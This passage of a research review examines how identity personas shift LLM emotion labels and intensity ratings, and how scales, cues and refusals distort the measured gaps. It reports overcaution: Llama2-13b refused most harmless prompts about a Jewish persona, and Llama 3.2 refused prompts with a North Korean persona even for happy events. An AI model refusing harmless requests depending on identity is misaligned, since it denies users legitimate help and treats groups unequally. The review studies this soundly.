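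Those results come from a second task, in which the model wrote a reply to the user. An automatic system scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how far it explored feelings the user hadn't mentioned. Describing the user as Confucian lowered this score by 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the model, while describing them as English-speaking changed it by at most 0.16. As with Ha and colleagues' supportive messages, this score doesn't measure predicted intensity.

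The label "Confucian" may be partly responsible, because it is a category from a map of world cultures but in a prompt it names a philosophical tradition. In its replies to these users, LLaMA-3-70B used "filial" and "piety" unusually often. A user who said they were from South Korea might have received different replies.

### Religious personas

*Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of religious personas. It used 19 personas, made up of devout, practising and cultural versions of Jewish, Catholic, Protestant, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu personas, plus a non-religious one. Seven models, all now old, named the main emotion each persona would feel in each of 7,586 ISEAR events. With three wordings of the persona instruction, this produced about three million answers. The models did not rate how intense the emotion would be.

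Every model tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, even though the events came from a survey about feelings such as anger and shame. Other stereotypes varied between models. For Hindus, the Llama 2 models often answered "ahimsa", the principle of nonviolence, which isn't an emotion, while the Llama 3 models often answered nearly the opposite, "krodha", a Sanskrit word for wrath. Llama3-8b often answered "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining, for Jewish personas, but this word wasn't among the 25 most common answers of the larger Llama3-70b. GPT-4o showed only small differences between religions, except for Buddhists.

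Refusal rates varied even more. Llama2-13b refused 56% of the prompts with a Jewish persona, 32% of those with a Muslim one, and almost none with a non-religious one. Its results for the Jewish persona therefore come from fewer than half of the prompts. Llama3-8b refused 7% to 8% of the prompts for both the Jewish and Muslim personas, and Llama3-70b, Mistral and GPT-4o almost never refused. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe the refusals as exaggerated safety, since asking how a Jewish person would feel about a grandmother's death is harmless.

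No one seems to have repeated this experiment on current models. The closest successor is *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which includes religion among many identities.

### Errors in recognising emotions

Okawa and colleagues mainly study how models organise emotions, for instance whether they treat optimism as a kind of joy. To test personas, they had GPT-4o write 20 short scenarios for each of 135 emotion words, without using the word. Llama 3.1 405B then completed a sentence such as "As a Hindu, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". The researchers took the model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the 135 words. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to name each emotion, so a high probability for "anger" doesn't mean strong anger.

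Without a persona, the model chose the intended word 15% of the time, but a word from the right one of six broad groups 87% of the time. Most of its errors were therefore confusions between related emotions. Personas changed the errors in characteristic ways:

- An Asian persona often labelled anger, fear and sadness as "shame".
- A Hindu persona often labelled negative emotions as "guilt".
- Black personas labelled sadness as anger more often than White ones did.

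Some of these differences are smaller than they sound. The Asian and American personas chose different words for 531 of the 2,700 scenarios, but one of the main contrasts was that the Asian persona chose "shame" more often and the American persona chose "embarrassment" more often. Accuracy fell most for surprise, from 42% with no persona to 7% with a Black persona, but only three of the 135 words belong to the surprise group, so this was a drop from 25 to 4 correct answers out of 60.

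The term "error" also needs some caution here, because the correct answer is whatever emotion GPT-4o was told to write about. A reader who finds shame in a scenario about sadness may be right.

Okawa and colleagues suggest that the model reproduces human patterns, citing 60 participants who sorted the scenarios into six emotions. Both the Black participants and the Black persona tended to read fear as anger. But only 16 participants were Black and two were Asian, and the six options did not include shame or guilt. The study therefore can't show whether Asian or Hindu people make the errors that the model made when assigned those identities.

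### Race in words and in photographs

All of these experiments state the identity in words. A model that accepts images can also infer race from a face, which is closer to what would happen in a video call. Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*. They paired about 2,100 emotional events with 400 photographs of neutral faces and asked four open models to attribute an emotion, giving race in the text, in the image or in both. Neutral faces matter because a smile or a frown would have been a clue to the emotion.

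The models reproduced racial stereotypes with both text and photographs, but the effect was particularly noticeable with text. With photographs, the emotions they attributed were more skewed for people with darker skin. These results again measure which emotion the models choose.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) asked models how polite or offensive an utterance was. The models showed much more bias when the text named the speaker's race than when an image showed it. Tests with written labels may therefore overstate the bias a model would show if it were given only an image of the person. Photographs aren't a neutral substitute, though, because faces also differ in age, attractiveness and many other respects.

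### Agreement between the studies

The studies differ in how the identity reaches the model and in what the model's answer measures.

| Study | Where the identity appears | What the model gives | What this measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues | Persona instruction | One of three words on six scales | Tone |
| Malik and colleagues | User's description of themselves | An emotion word, and separately a reply | Choice of emotion, converted to intensity; content of the reply |
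| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Persona instruction | An emotion word | Choice of emotion |
| Okawa and colleagues | Start of a sentence that the model completes | Probabilities of 135 emotion words | Choice of emotion |
| Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues | Text, photograph or both | An emotion | Choice of emotion |

The results are most consistent for Black identities. Black personas gave higher anger and fear ratings than White ones in most of AlDahoul and colleagues' comparisons. Llama 3.1 405B changed sadness to anger when given a Black persona. Most of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's trained predictors also gave higher anger and fear scores to sentences with African American names. Because the pattern appears in such different systems and tasks, it is unlikely to come from the wording of one prompt.

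This finding doesn't match the belief, which Trawalter, Deska and their colleagues documented in the United States, that Black people feel less pain and distress. A model that had absorbed only that belief would presumably make Black personas less upset by bad news. Both findings can be true, because a model might name a negative emotion more often for Black people and still rate it as weaker. AlDahoul and colleagues' scales can't detect this, but asking the same personas for a rating from 0 to 100 could.

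For Asian identities, the studies agree only in part. Malik and colleagues found less anger and more sadness for Confucian users, and Okawa and colleagues found that an Asian persona turned anger into shame. In AlDahoul and colleagues' results for unlabelled headlines, Asian personas were more fearful than White ones in all four models, but clearly angrier only in Nemotron. These results fit a stereotype of Asians as turning negative feelings inward, but "Asian" and "Confucian" aren't the same group, and Llama 4 Scout's happier Asian personas don't fit the stereotype.

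There is less evidence on nationality. Malik and colleagues' eight cultures each combine many countries, so their results can't show how a model treats Egyptians or Germans. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman and colleagues used personas from individual countries and compared them with survey respondents, but they asked for an emotion instead of a rating.

The effects of religion vary the most from model to model. Hardly any stereotype recurs across the models, apart from that of the compassionate Buddhist. Llama 2 associated Hindus with nonviolence, Llama 3 with wrath, Mistral with disappointment and Llama 3.1 405B with guilt. Different prompts may explain some of this variation, but Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used the same prompts for the first three models. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence of how another will portray a religion.

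## Comparing model answers with human answers

A gap between a model's answers for two identities shows that its answers change with the prompt, but not which answer is wrong. To decide that, researchers need to compare the answers with a reference outside the model. They have used three: the emotions ISEAR respondents attached to their own experiences, the answer key of a psychological test, and survey ratings from the cultures a model had to imitate. Only the survey ratings measure how strong an emotion is.

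### Nationality personas and the ISEAR respondents

Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested four models from 2024 using personas from 110 countries, 22 in each of the United Nations' five regional groups. As each persona, the models named the main emotion they would feel in each ISEAR event. Asia-Pacific personas answered "shame" unusually often, and African personas "fear", "joy" and "disappointment". Western European personas leaned towards "embarrassment" and "regret", and Eastern European ones towards "frustration" and "disgust".

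Of 400 comparisons between regions, 380 were statistically significant, but with so many answers per region, even a difference as small as 5.0% versus 5.2% would be significant. The patterns also vary by model. Gemma2, for example, showed no significant difference in shame between Asia-Pacific and African personas.

The models' explanations show more clearly how they stereotype. For "Heated discussion with spouse concerning new house", Llama 3.2 answered "shame" as a Chinese person and appealed to Confucian values. As an Indian it answered "frustration" and explained that heated discussions would be common in India. As an American it answered "anxiety" and gave a personal reason instead of a cultural one, worry that the argument might harm the relationship.

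Llama 3.2 also refused 6.0% of the prompts with Asia-Pacific personas, compared with 3.6% of those with African ones. Most of this difference comes from North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Afghanistan, without which the Asia-Pacific rate would be about 3.9%. The model refused 27% of the prompts with a North Korean persona, even for happy events such as a father's return home after a long illness, and 15% of those with a Saudi one. The other three models almost never refused.

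Kamruzzaman and colleagues limited the models' answers to ISEAR's seven emotions and checked them against the labels that respondents in 16 countries had chosen themselves. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy for each emotion, averaged over the four models.

| Emotion | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 85% (Australia) | 98% (Zambia) |
| Sadness | 75% (China) | 95% (Austria) |
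| Fear | 59% (China) | 82% (Austria) |
| Guilt | 47% (China) | 87% (Australia) |
| Anger | 33% (Sweden) | 66% (Malawi) |
| Disgust | 31% (Zambia) | 70% (Spain) |
| Shame | 20% (Australia, United States) | 65% (Malawi) |

They conclude that the models match people well on joy and sadness but poorly on other negative emotions. However, the measure overstates the match on sadness because it counts how many sad events a model labels as sad, but not how many other events it also labels as sad. A model that always answered "sadness" would score 100% on sadness.

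(Their figures for personas with a gender need checking. Adding "a male" raised the accuracy for anger by exactly 0.05 in 15 of the 16 countries, which is hard to explain if the measurements are independent.)

These respondents probably don't represent their nations well. Most were students in the 1980s and early 1990s and would now be roughly 56 to 64. Hanel and Vione (2016), in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, compared students with the general public in 59 countries on 12 measures of personality and attitudes. Some differences were substantial, and they followed no consistent pattern across countries, so researchers can't correct for them by a fixed amount. None of the 12 measures was emotion intensity, but there is no obvious reason to expect students to represent the public better on it.

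Unrepresentative respondents are a smaller problem for individual labels than for national averages. A Swedish student who said that an event made her angry is the best authority on how it made her feel, even if she was not a typical Swede. Her answer is weak evidence only when someone uses it to establish what Swedes in general feel.

### The persona or the event

Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared each persona with respondents from the same country, so China's low scores could come from the Chinese persona or from the events that Chinese students described. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) separated these two explanations. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, labeled 350 ISEAR events from each of 15 countries. Each model labeled every event under all 15 nationality personas, which produced 472,500 answers in total.

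Accuracy varied far more with the event's country than with the persona's. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 62% to 80% depending on the event's country, but only from 72% to 75% depending on the persona's. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results.

| Events from | Average over all 15 personas | Persona from the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 80% | 81% |
| Malawi | 80% | 80% |
| United States | 73% | 72% |
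| Zambia | 69% | 68% |
| China | 62% | 67% |

Across all 15 countries, GPT-4o averaged 74.1% when the persona and the event came from the same country, and 73.9% over all pairings. A matching persona helped noticeably only for China, where it got about 17 more events right out of 350. Turdubaeva and Lee also cite Austria and Malawi as examples of this benefit, but every persona did well on those countries' events, and the Indian persona did best on Malawi's.

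GPT-4o's Chinese persona was among the most accurate over all events, so the low scores for China in the earlier study probably come mostly from the events themselves. The reason those events are hard is unclear. The models were given English translations, which may have lost some of the meaning, or they may have too little information about Chinese life. The events may also be ambiguous to anyone but their writers. Having Chinese and foreign readers label the same texts would help to decide between these explanations.

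The results also confirm the doubt about sadness. Mistral recognised 95% of the sad events but also labelled many others as sad, especially events of anger, disgust and shame. All six models did well on joy, even by a measure that penalises false alarms.

### A test with an answer key

The ISEAR labels are open to dispute, because a reader who sees guilt where the writer reported shame isn't obviously wrong. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, which has fixed correct answers. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the test-taker must choose what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy, and the other options are pride, relief, hope and guilt.

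The researchers gave 15 models this test with and without a profile of the user. The questions are about other people, so the user's background should not affect the answers. To make sure of this, annotators judged whether people from different backgrounds would answer each question differently, and the researchers dropped nine of the 42 questions as a result.

Each of the 30 profiles has an advantaged and a disadvantaged version. In one pair, the advantaged version describes a white man with an endowed chair at an Ivy League university, and the disadvantaged version describes a Black woman who teaches part-time at three community colleges. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models.

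| Model | No profile | Advantaged profiles | Disadvantaged profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Accuracy changed significantly with both kinds of profile in 11 of the 15 models, falling in ten and rising in GPT-OSS. The falls alone are not evidence of social bias, because any irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy. When Fang and colleagues put an unrelated conversation before each question, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 69% to 44%, whereas user profiles lowered it by less than two percentage points.

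Comparing the two kinds of profile with each other is fairer, because both add text. Six models did significantly better with the advantaged profiles, by one to five points, and one did better with the disadvantaged ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap of 2.7 points is about one question out of 33. The paired profiles differ in race, gender, wealth and occupation at once, so they can't show which of these mattered.

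A second experiment used 81 profiles that combined three ages, three genders, three religions and three races. Describing the user as Muslim instead of Christian lowered the probability of a correct answer by 6.1 percentage points in Mistral Large V2, or two to three questions on the test, and by 2.3 points in Qwen3-4B without reasoning. The 1.3-point drop in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), and the probability rose by 3.3 points in a smaller DeepSeek model (p = 0.051). Muslim profiles therefore led to worse answers in only some models. None of the reductions for Black profiles was significant.

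Fang and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from two small models using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The preferred answers were correct and ignored irrelevant details about the user. After training on about 500 pairs, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the emotion test rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, and its gap between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles went from 5.5 points to −2.3, slightly favouring the disadvantaged. Qwen-3-1.7B's gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4.

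The training also made both models worse at following instructions, with scores falling from 59.5% to 55.4% and from 60.9% to 58.8%. This may be because a model that learns to disregard part of its prompt also disregards parts that matter. The training data left out questions where the user's background should affect the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could still use a profile when they should.

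### Ratings from people in the same cultures

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing models' intensity ratings against people's. It uses an earlier survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated 12 emotions in four everyday situations from 1 to 6. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered the same questions in the role of a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile. Each model answered every question 190 times so that the researchers could compare the spread of answers as well as the average.

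The ratings concern how strongly people express an emotion, which can differ from how strongly they feel it. A model could therefore predict Chileans' expressions accurately but still misjudge their feelings. Yeung, Albert and colleagues (2026) measured this difference among 12,549 people in 48 nations in *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?*

The survey distinguished engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, which connect people, from disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, which assert a person's independence. The table shows how many of the six models reproduced each of five patterns in people's answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran the Latin American prompts in Spanish, then repeated them in English.

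| Pattern in people's ratings | Models, Spanish prompts | Models, English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 | 6 |
| European Americans do the reverse | 0 | 0 |
| Among positive emotions, the lead of engaging ones is larger for Latin Americans | 0 | 4 |
| Among negative emotions, the lead of disengaging ones is larger for European Americans | 2 | 4 |
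| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 | 5 |

With Spanish prompts, the models usually got the differences between the cultures wrong, and three rated European Americans as more expressive overall. With English prompts, most models got these differences right. Much of the apparent cultural error therefore came from comparing answers in two languages. (The results for negative emotions need some caution, because the paper's text and its table disagree on whether guilt and anger are engaging.)

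There is stronger evidence for the error about European Americans. When positive and negative emotions were combined, all six models predicted that this group would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, but people reported the opposite. When the models had to choose between two emotions instead of rating each, only Gemini got this right, by a narrow margin. The error is surprising because the training text covers European Americans so well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may have taught them to favour warm emotions.

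The models' answers were also much less varied than people's. To measure variety, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated an effective number of rating points:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers at point i of the scale. If half the answers are 4 and half are 5, N is 2, and if all six points are equally common, N is 6. For the United States it was 4.9 among people and 2.8 among the models. Raising the temperature left most models' variety unchanged and did not reliably bring them closer to people.

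This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the human answers came from hundreds of people and the model's came from one persona described in a few words. But many researchers use a single country label to represent a population. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found the same narrowness in surveys of values, where models given a country label also fell short of that country's actual position. It proposes building the simulated population from the range of values that real respondents report.

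### The case for accurate ratings

Equal ratings are inaccurate if groups report different intensities, and there is evidence that some do. *Emotions in “the world”*, a study in cultural psychology, cites comparisons of North America and Japan in which emotions that fitted each culture's goals were the most common and intense. North Americans experienced anger more often, and Japanese people experienced relatively more shame.

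Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make the most developed argument against treating every difference as bias. They found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models reward ignoring group membership. They think ignoring it is often a mistake, as when a model denies that the American draft applies only to men, or treats calling a Muslim a terrorist as no more harmful than calling anyone else one. They ask researchers to state whether a test concerns facts or values. This is often unclear in emotion intensity tests that swap the person's identity, because "How sad was this person?" sounds like a factual question, but the requirement that answers be equal across groups usually rests on a value.

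In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out whether a difference between groups matters. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether the difference mattered before answering. Of five methods, this was the best at recognising justified differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. Similarly, equal intensity ratings may come from a shortcut rather than a judgment that the groups feel the same.

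A human reference can also show whether a gap is too large or too small, which the equal-treatment standard can't do. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) does this for gender, using a personality trait called Emotionality. American women and men differ on it by 0.98 standard deviations. Claude's answers implied a difference of 1.69, GPT's 1.38 and Gemini's 0.74. All three would count as biased under the equal-treatment standard, but the human figure suggests that Claude and GPT exaggerate a real difference and Gemini understates it. However, if a model's answers vary less than people's, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues found, the same gap in points equals more standard deviations, so some of the apparent exaggeration may come from this lower variation.

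### The case for equal ratings

The case for equal ratings starts from the fact that a group average describes hardly anyone in the group. Assuming that what holds for a group also holds for its individual members is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that giving a model annotators' sociodemographic attributes did not significantly improve its predictions of whether each annotator would judge a text toxic.

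The ISEAR ratings suggest how little an accurate stereotype would gain, since the vast majority of their variance lies within countries, as Matsumoto and colleagues found. Suppose that people's intensity ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and that countries account for 5% of the variance. Suppose also that a model starts from the overall mean and moves its estimate k times as far as the true national average lies from it. Its mean squared error is then

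E² = 380 + 20(k − 1)²

where 380 is the variance within countries and 20 the variance between them.

| How the model uses nationality | k | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 20.0 |
| Uses the true national averages | 1 | 19.5 |
| Doubles the differences | 2 | 20.0 |
| Triples the differences | 3 | 21.4 |

Knowing exactly how countries differ would improve a typical estimate by half a point. A model that doubled the real differences would do no better than one that ignored nationality, and a model that tripled them would do worse. This calculation is rough, partly because ISEAR respondents described different events, and nationality might explain more if they had all described the same one. But the gain would have to be several times larger to justify much risk of exaggerating the differences.

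In the same example, equal ratings would mislead someone using a model to estimate distress in a whole country. A typical country's average lies about 4.5 points from the overall mean. That is small compared with the differences between individuals, but those differences average out over thousands of people and the 4.5 points remain, so the estimate would be consistently wrong.

The choice therefore depends on what the rating is for. A simulated survey should reproduce the population's averages and spread, which equal ratings can't do. When a model judges one person, equal ratings are the better default, because the possible gain from varying them is small and nobody has the data to achieve it. In tests like Fang and colleagues', the conflict doesn't arise, because the user's religion has no bearing on what Kevin feels and the accurate rating is therefore the same for every religion.

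The hardest cases are events that mean different things to different people, such as an encounter with racism. These differences can justify a gap between groups only if the gap grows when the event concerns the group. The gap that AlDahoul and colleagues found between Black and White personas was about as large for unrelated headlines as for related ones.

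## How wording, scales, refusals and statistics change the measured gap

Under either standard, a gap is worth judging only if another reasonable version of the test would produce roughly the same gap. Researchers have checked this by changing the identity cue, the scale or the order of the questions. Most of their experiments use other tasks, such as giving advice or grading essays, so they show where a test of emotion intensity could go wrong but not by how many points.

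### Labels, names and hints

A prompt can state that someone is Black, or it can suggest it through a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether these cues lead to the same conclusion about bias. They used 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, chosen so that the right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

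In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, one cue showed higher outcomes for Black users and another showed lower ones, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. If the direction most cues agree on counts as correct, a test with a single cue would get the direction of the race gap wrong 32.4% of the time. Some of these reversals probably involve very small gaps, because names and earlier conversations mostly produced outcomes close to parity.

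The disagreement arises partly because the models often fail to pick up the intended identity. Tonneau and colleagues had the models guess each user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often two of the models guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
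| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

A small gap in a test with names may therefore mean only that the model didn't connect the names with a race. A model can also show a large gap without identifying race. OLMo2-7B never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialects than the other models' answers did. Rewriting a request in another dialect also changes its grammar and reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

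*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six persona cues in seven models. It tested for differences by gender, race and age in eight tasks, for a total of 24 combinations. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in only one combination, while explicit statements in the user's message produced one in 20 of the 24. Real earlier conversations produced significant differences in nine combinations, and another cue led to exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

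Answers under different cues were nevertheless highly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96. This is weak evidence that the gaps between groups are stable, because the correlation is calculated across all the questions, and ratings vary far more between questions than between personas. A model that rates a bereavement near 90 and a spilled coffee near 20 under every cue will show a high correlation, even if the gap between two groups is +3 points with one cue and −3 with another.

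Using earlier conversations is also a problem because groups talk about different things. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added advice questions to real conversations whose users had reported their age, religion, ethnicity and other attributes. Many differences between groups were significant, but even the most distinct groups got different answers to at most 2.5 of 50 questions. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the answers better than the user's group did. If Muslim and Hindu users had discussed different topics, a gap between them could come from the topics alone.

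Explicit labels are the best way to test whether a stated identity changes a rating, because they alter little else and the model usually recognises them. However, prompts with explicit labels are unlike most real conversations and tend to produce the most differences. To support a claim about how a model treats a group in general, a study needs to test at least one other cue, check that the model recognises it, and report the results for each cue separately instead of averaging them.

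### How many attributes to mention

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) prompted five open models with personas built from every possible combination of the attributes recorded for human annotators, such as age, gender and occupation. The models' answers usually agreed best with the annotators' when the prompt included one to three attributes, and agreement fell when it included all of them.

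One of the five tasks was choosing the emotion in ISEAR events, where the demographic attributes included country and religion. Adding age to the prompt helped most, with gains of 12.9 percentage points for Mistral and 3.8 for Qwen. Gemma and DeepSeek did worse with every demographic prompt than without one.

The peak comes partly from the method, which compares only the best set of attributes of each size. Eight attributes can form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the sets of three have many more chances to score high by luck. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because there are more sets of four (70) and they did not score highest.

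An intensity test is safest when it mentions only the attribute under study. If it needs other attributes, every condition should include the same ones. Otherwise, a gap between "a Muslim" and "a 40-year-old Christian teacher" could come from the length of the description. Measuring how a model treats Black Muslims requires a separate set of swaps.

### The numbers on the scale

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in length and in whether they included decimals or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved the average score by about a tenth of the scale's range. When Jo and colleagues divided the range into low, middle and high, about one text in five changed category.

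Toxicity scores were the least stable, and 29% to 40% of texts changed toxicity category, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. Toxicity, like emotion intensity, runs from none to a lot, while sentiment runs between two opposites. On scales with negative numbers, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it was the midpoint. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend that scales for qualities like toxicity start at "none" and have no negative values. Giving the models detailed scoring criteria did not make the scores more stable.

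Unusual endpoints can have a much larger effect. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted the grades to a 0–100 range. After conversion, 14.2% of grades differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–5 scale. In a further test, 16% differed by that much on a 6–7 scale, compared with 81.5% on the equally wide 6.2–7.2 scale.

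*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, among ordinary scales, models agreed with people most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale.

A new scale doesn't necessarily change an intensity gap. If it raises every rating by 10 points, the difference between two groups stays the same. The gap changes if the new scale compresses the ratings or affects one identity more than another, as may have happened when Llama-3.1-8B's nationality gap shrank on Hou and colleagues' shorter scale. The scale studies did not vary identity, so we can't tell from them how common this is. Researchers could check for it by repeating the test on a second scale and comparing the gaps as shares of each scale's range.

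### Favoured numbers and token probabilities

A 0–100 scale also has fewer usable values than it appears to. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, describe how models' ratings cluster on a few numbers, often multiples of 5 or 10. Training text may be one cause, since in one large collection "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

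Models can also cluster their ratings on a few values when the scale is shorter. Llama-3.3-70B rated most political advertisements either 1 or 8 for negativity on a scale from 1 to 9. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 law essays either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written explanations were coherent.

If a model rounds to the nearest five, estimates of 77 and 78 become 75 and 80, while estimates of 78 and 82 both become 80. These errors mostly cancel over many events if the estimates are well spread out. If a model uses only two values, the mean gap depends on how often an identity swap moves an event from one value to the other. With values of 3.5 and 7.5, a gap of 0.2 means that 5 more events in 100 received the higher value for one group, although each event's rating either stayed the same or changed by 4 points.

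Models may also avoid the ends of a scale. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), GPT-5 gave the top score of 5 to 26 clinical drawings that deserved a 4 but to only 22 that deserved a 5. A ceiling effect can therefore begin below the top of the scale, so researchers should check for bunched ratings anywhere, not just near 100.

One remedy is to use the probabilities behind the answer. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Licht and colleagues calculate the weighted mean

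r = Σ s·P(s) / Σ P(s)

where s runs over the allowed scores and P(s) is the probability of each. The table gives invented probabilities for one event with three identity labels.

| Label | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Written rating | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 7 | 6.55 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 6 | 6.45 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 7 | 6.95 |

A and B differ by one point in their written ratings but by only 0.1 in their weighted means. A and C have the same written rating, but their weighted means differ by 0.4.

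In most of Licht and colleagues' tests, weighted means agreed with human judgments better than written scores did. They helped little with Llama-3.3-70B, which put nearly all its probability on one number. The method is also awkward on a 0–100 scale, because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. Companies that offer closed models often reveal few or none of the probabilities. The method suits current reasoning models poorly, because reasoning before the answer can concentrate the probability on a single number.

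If the probabilities are unavailable, researchers can ask the model for the same rating several times, with some randomness in its output, and average the answers. The written rating is still worth reporting separately, since it is what a user would see.

### Strictness in general and toward one group

Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, distinguishes a persona that rates everyone's sadness low from one that rates only Muslims' sadness low. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied it to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The models answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence.

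Their model predicts the odds that a rater chooses one response rather than the next lower one, such as "strongly agree" rather than "agree". In words, the formula is:

log-odds of the higher response = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − overall severity of the rater − threshold for that step − extra severity of the rater toward comments about that group

Here, a severe rater is one who is slow to call something hateful. Suppose an average rater is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring responses, so the log-odds are 0. A rater whose overall severity is 0.5 lower chooses the more hateful response 62% of the time, whichever group the comment is about. If that rater's severity is a further 0.4 lower for comments about Muslims, the share rises to 71% for those comments.

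Of these 126 extra terms (nine models times 14 target groups), 82 were significant. About 13 would be significant by chance even at the loosest threshold that Sachdeva and Boudol mark (p < 0.1). All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the models' overall severity predicted, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models gave lower ratings than predicted and the less capable ones gave higher ratings.

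These terms measure departures from human ratings, because Sachdeva and Boudol took each comment's hatefulness from human annotators. If the annotators themselves underrated hatred of Muslims, an accurate model would appear to overrate it. An identity swap avoids this problem because it pairs the same event with every identity label. In an intensity test, the event would replace the comment, the persona would be the rater and the experiencer's group would be the target. The last term would show whether a Hindu persona rates Muslims' emotions as less intense than its general strictness and the usual ratings for Muslims would predict.

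The method also checks whether raters use the scale in order. For three of the most extreme questions, on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between responses were out of sequence, which suggests that the models skipped some of the middle responses. The models agreed well on most questions, so agreement between models doesn't show that a scale works. If a model skips steps on an intensity scale, researchers can merge them with neighbouring steps and check whether the gap remains.

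Question order also affected the results. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful response. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds fell by nearly half. An intensity test that covers sadness, anger and fear in one prompt should therefore vary the order of the emotions, as AlDahoul and colleagues did with their answer options, or use a separate prompt for each emotion.

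### Ratings that are missing

Refusals are rarely random. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6 to guess users' backgrounds in 8,011 conversations, it gave no answer for 530, most of which were about controversial topics. If a model refuses more often for one group, how researchers treat the missing ratings can create a gap or hide one.

Suppose a model rates four events at 50, 60, 80 and 90 when the experiencer belongs to group A. The table shows three invented cases in which it refuses to rate some of the same events for group B. Each gap is group A's mean rating minus group B's.

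| Ratings for B if the model never refused | Refused for B | Gap with no refusals | Gap after dropping only the refused ratings | Gap after dropping those events for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 80, 90 | Fourth event | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
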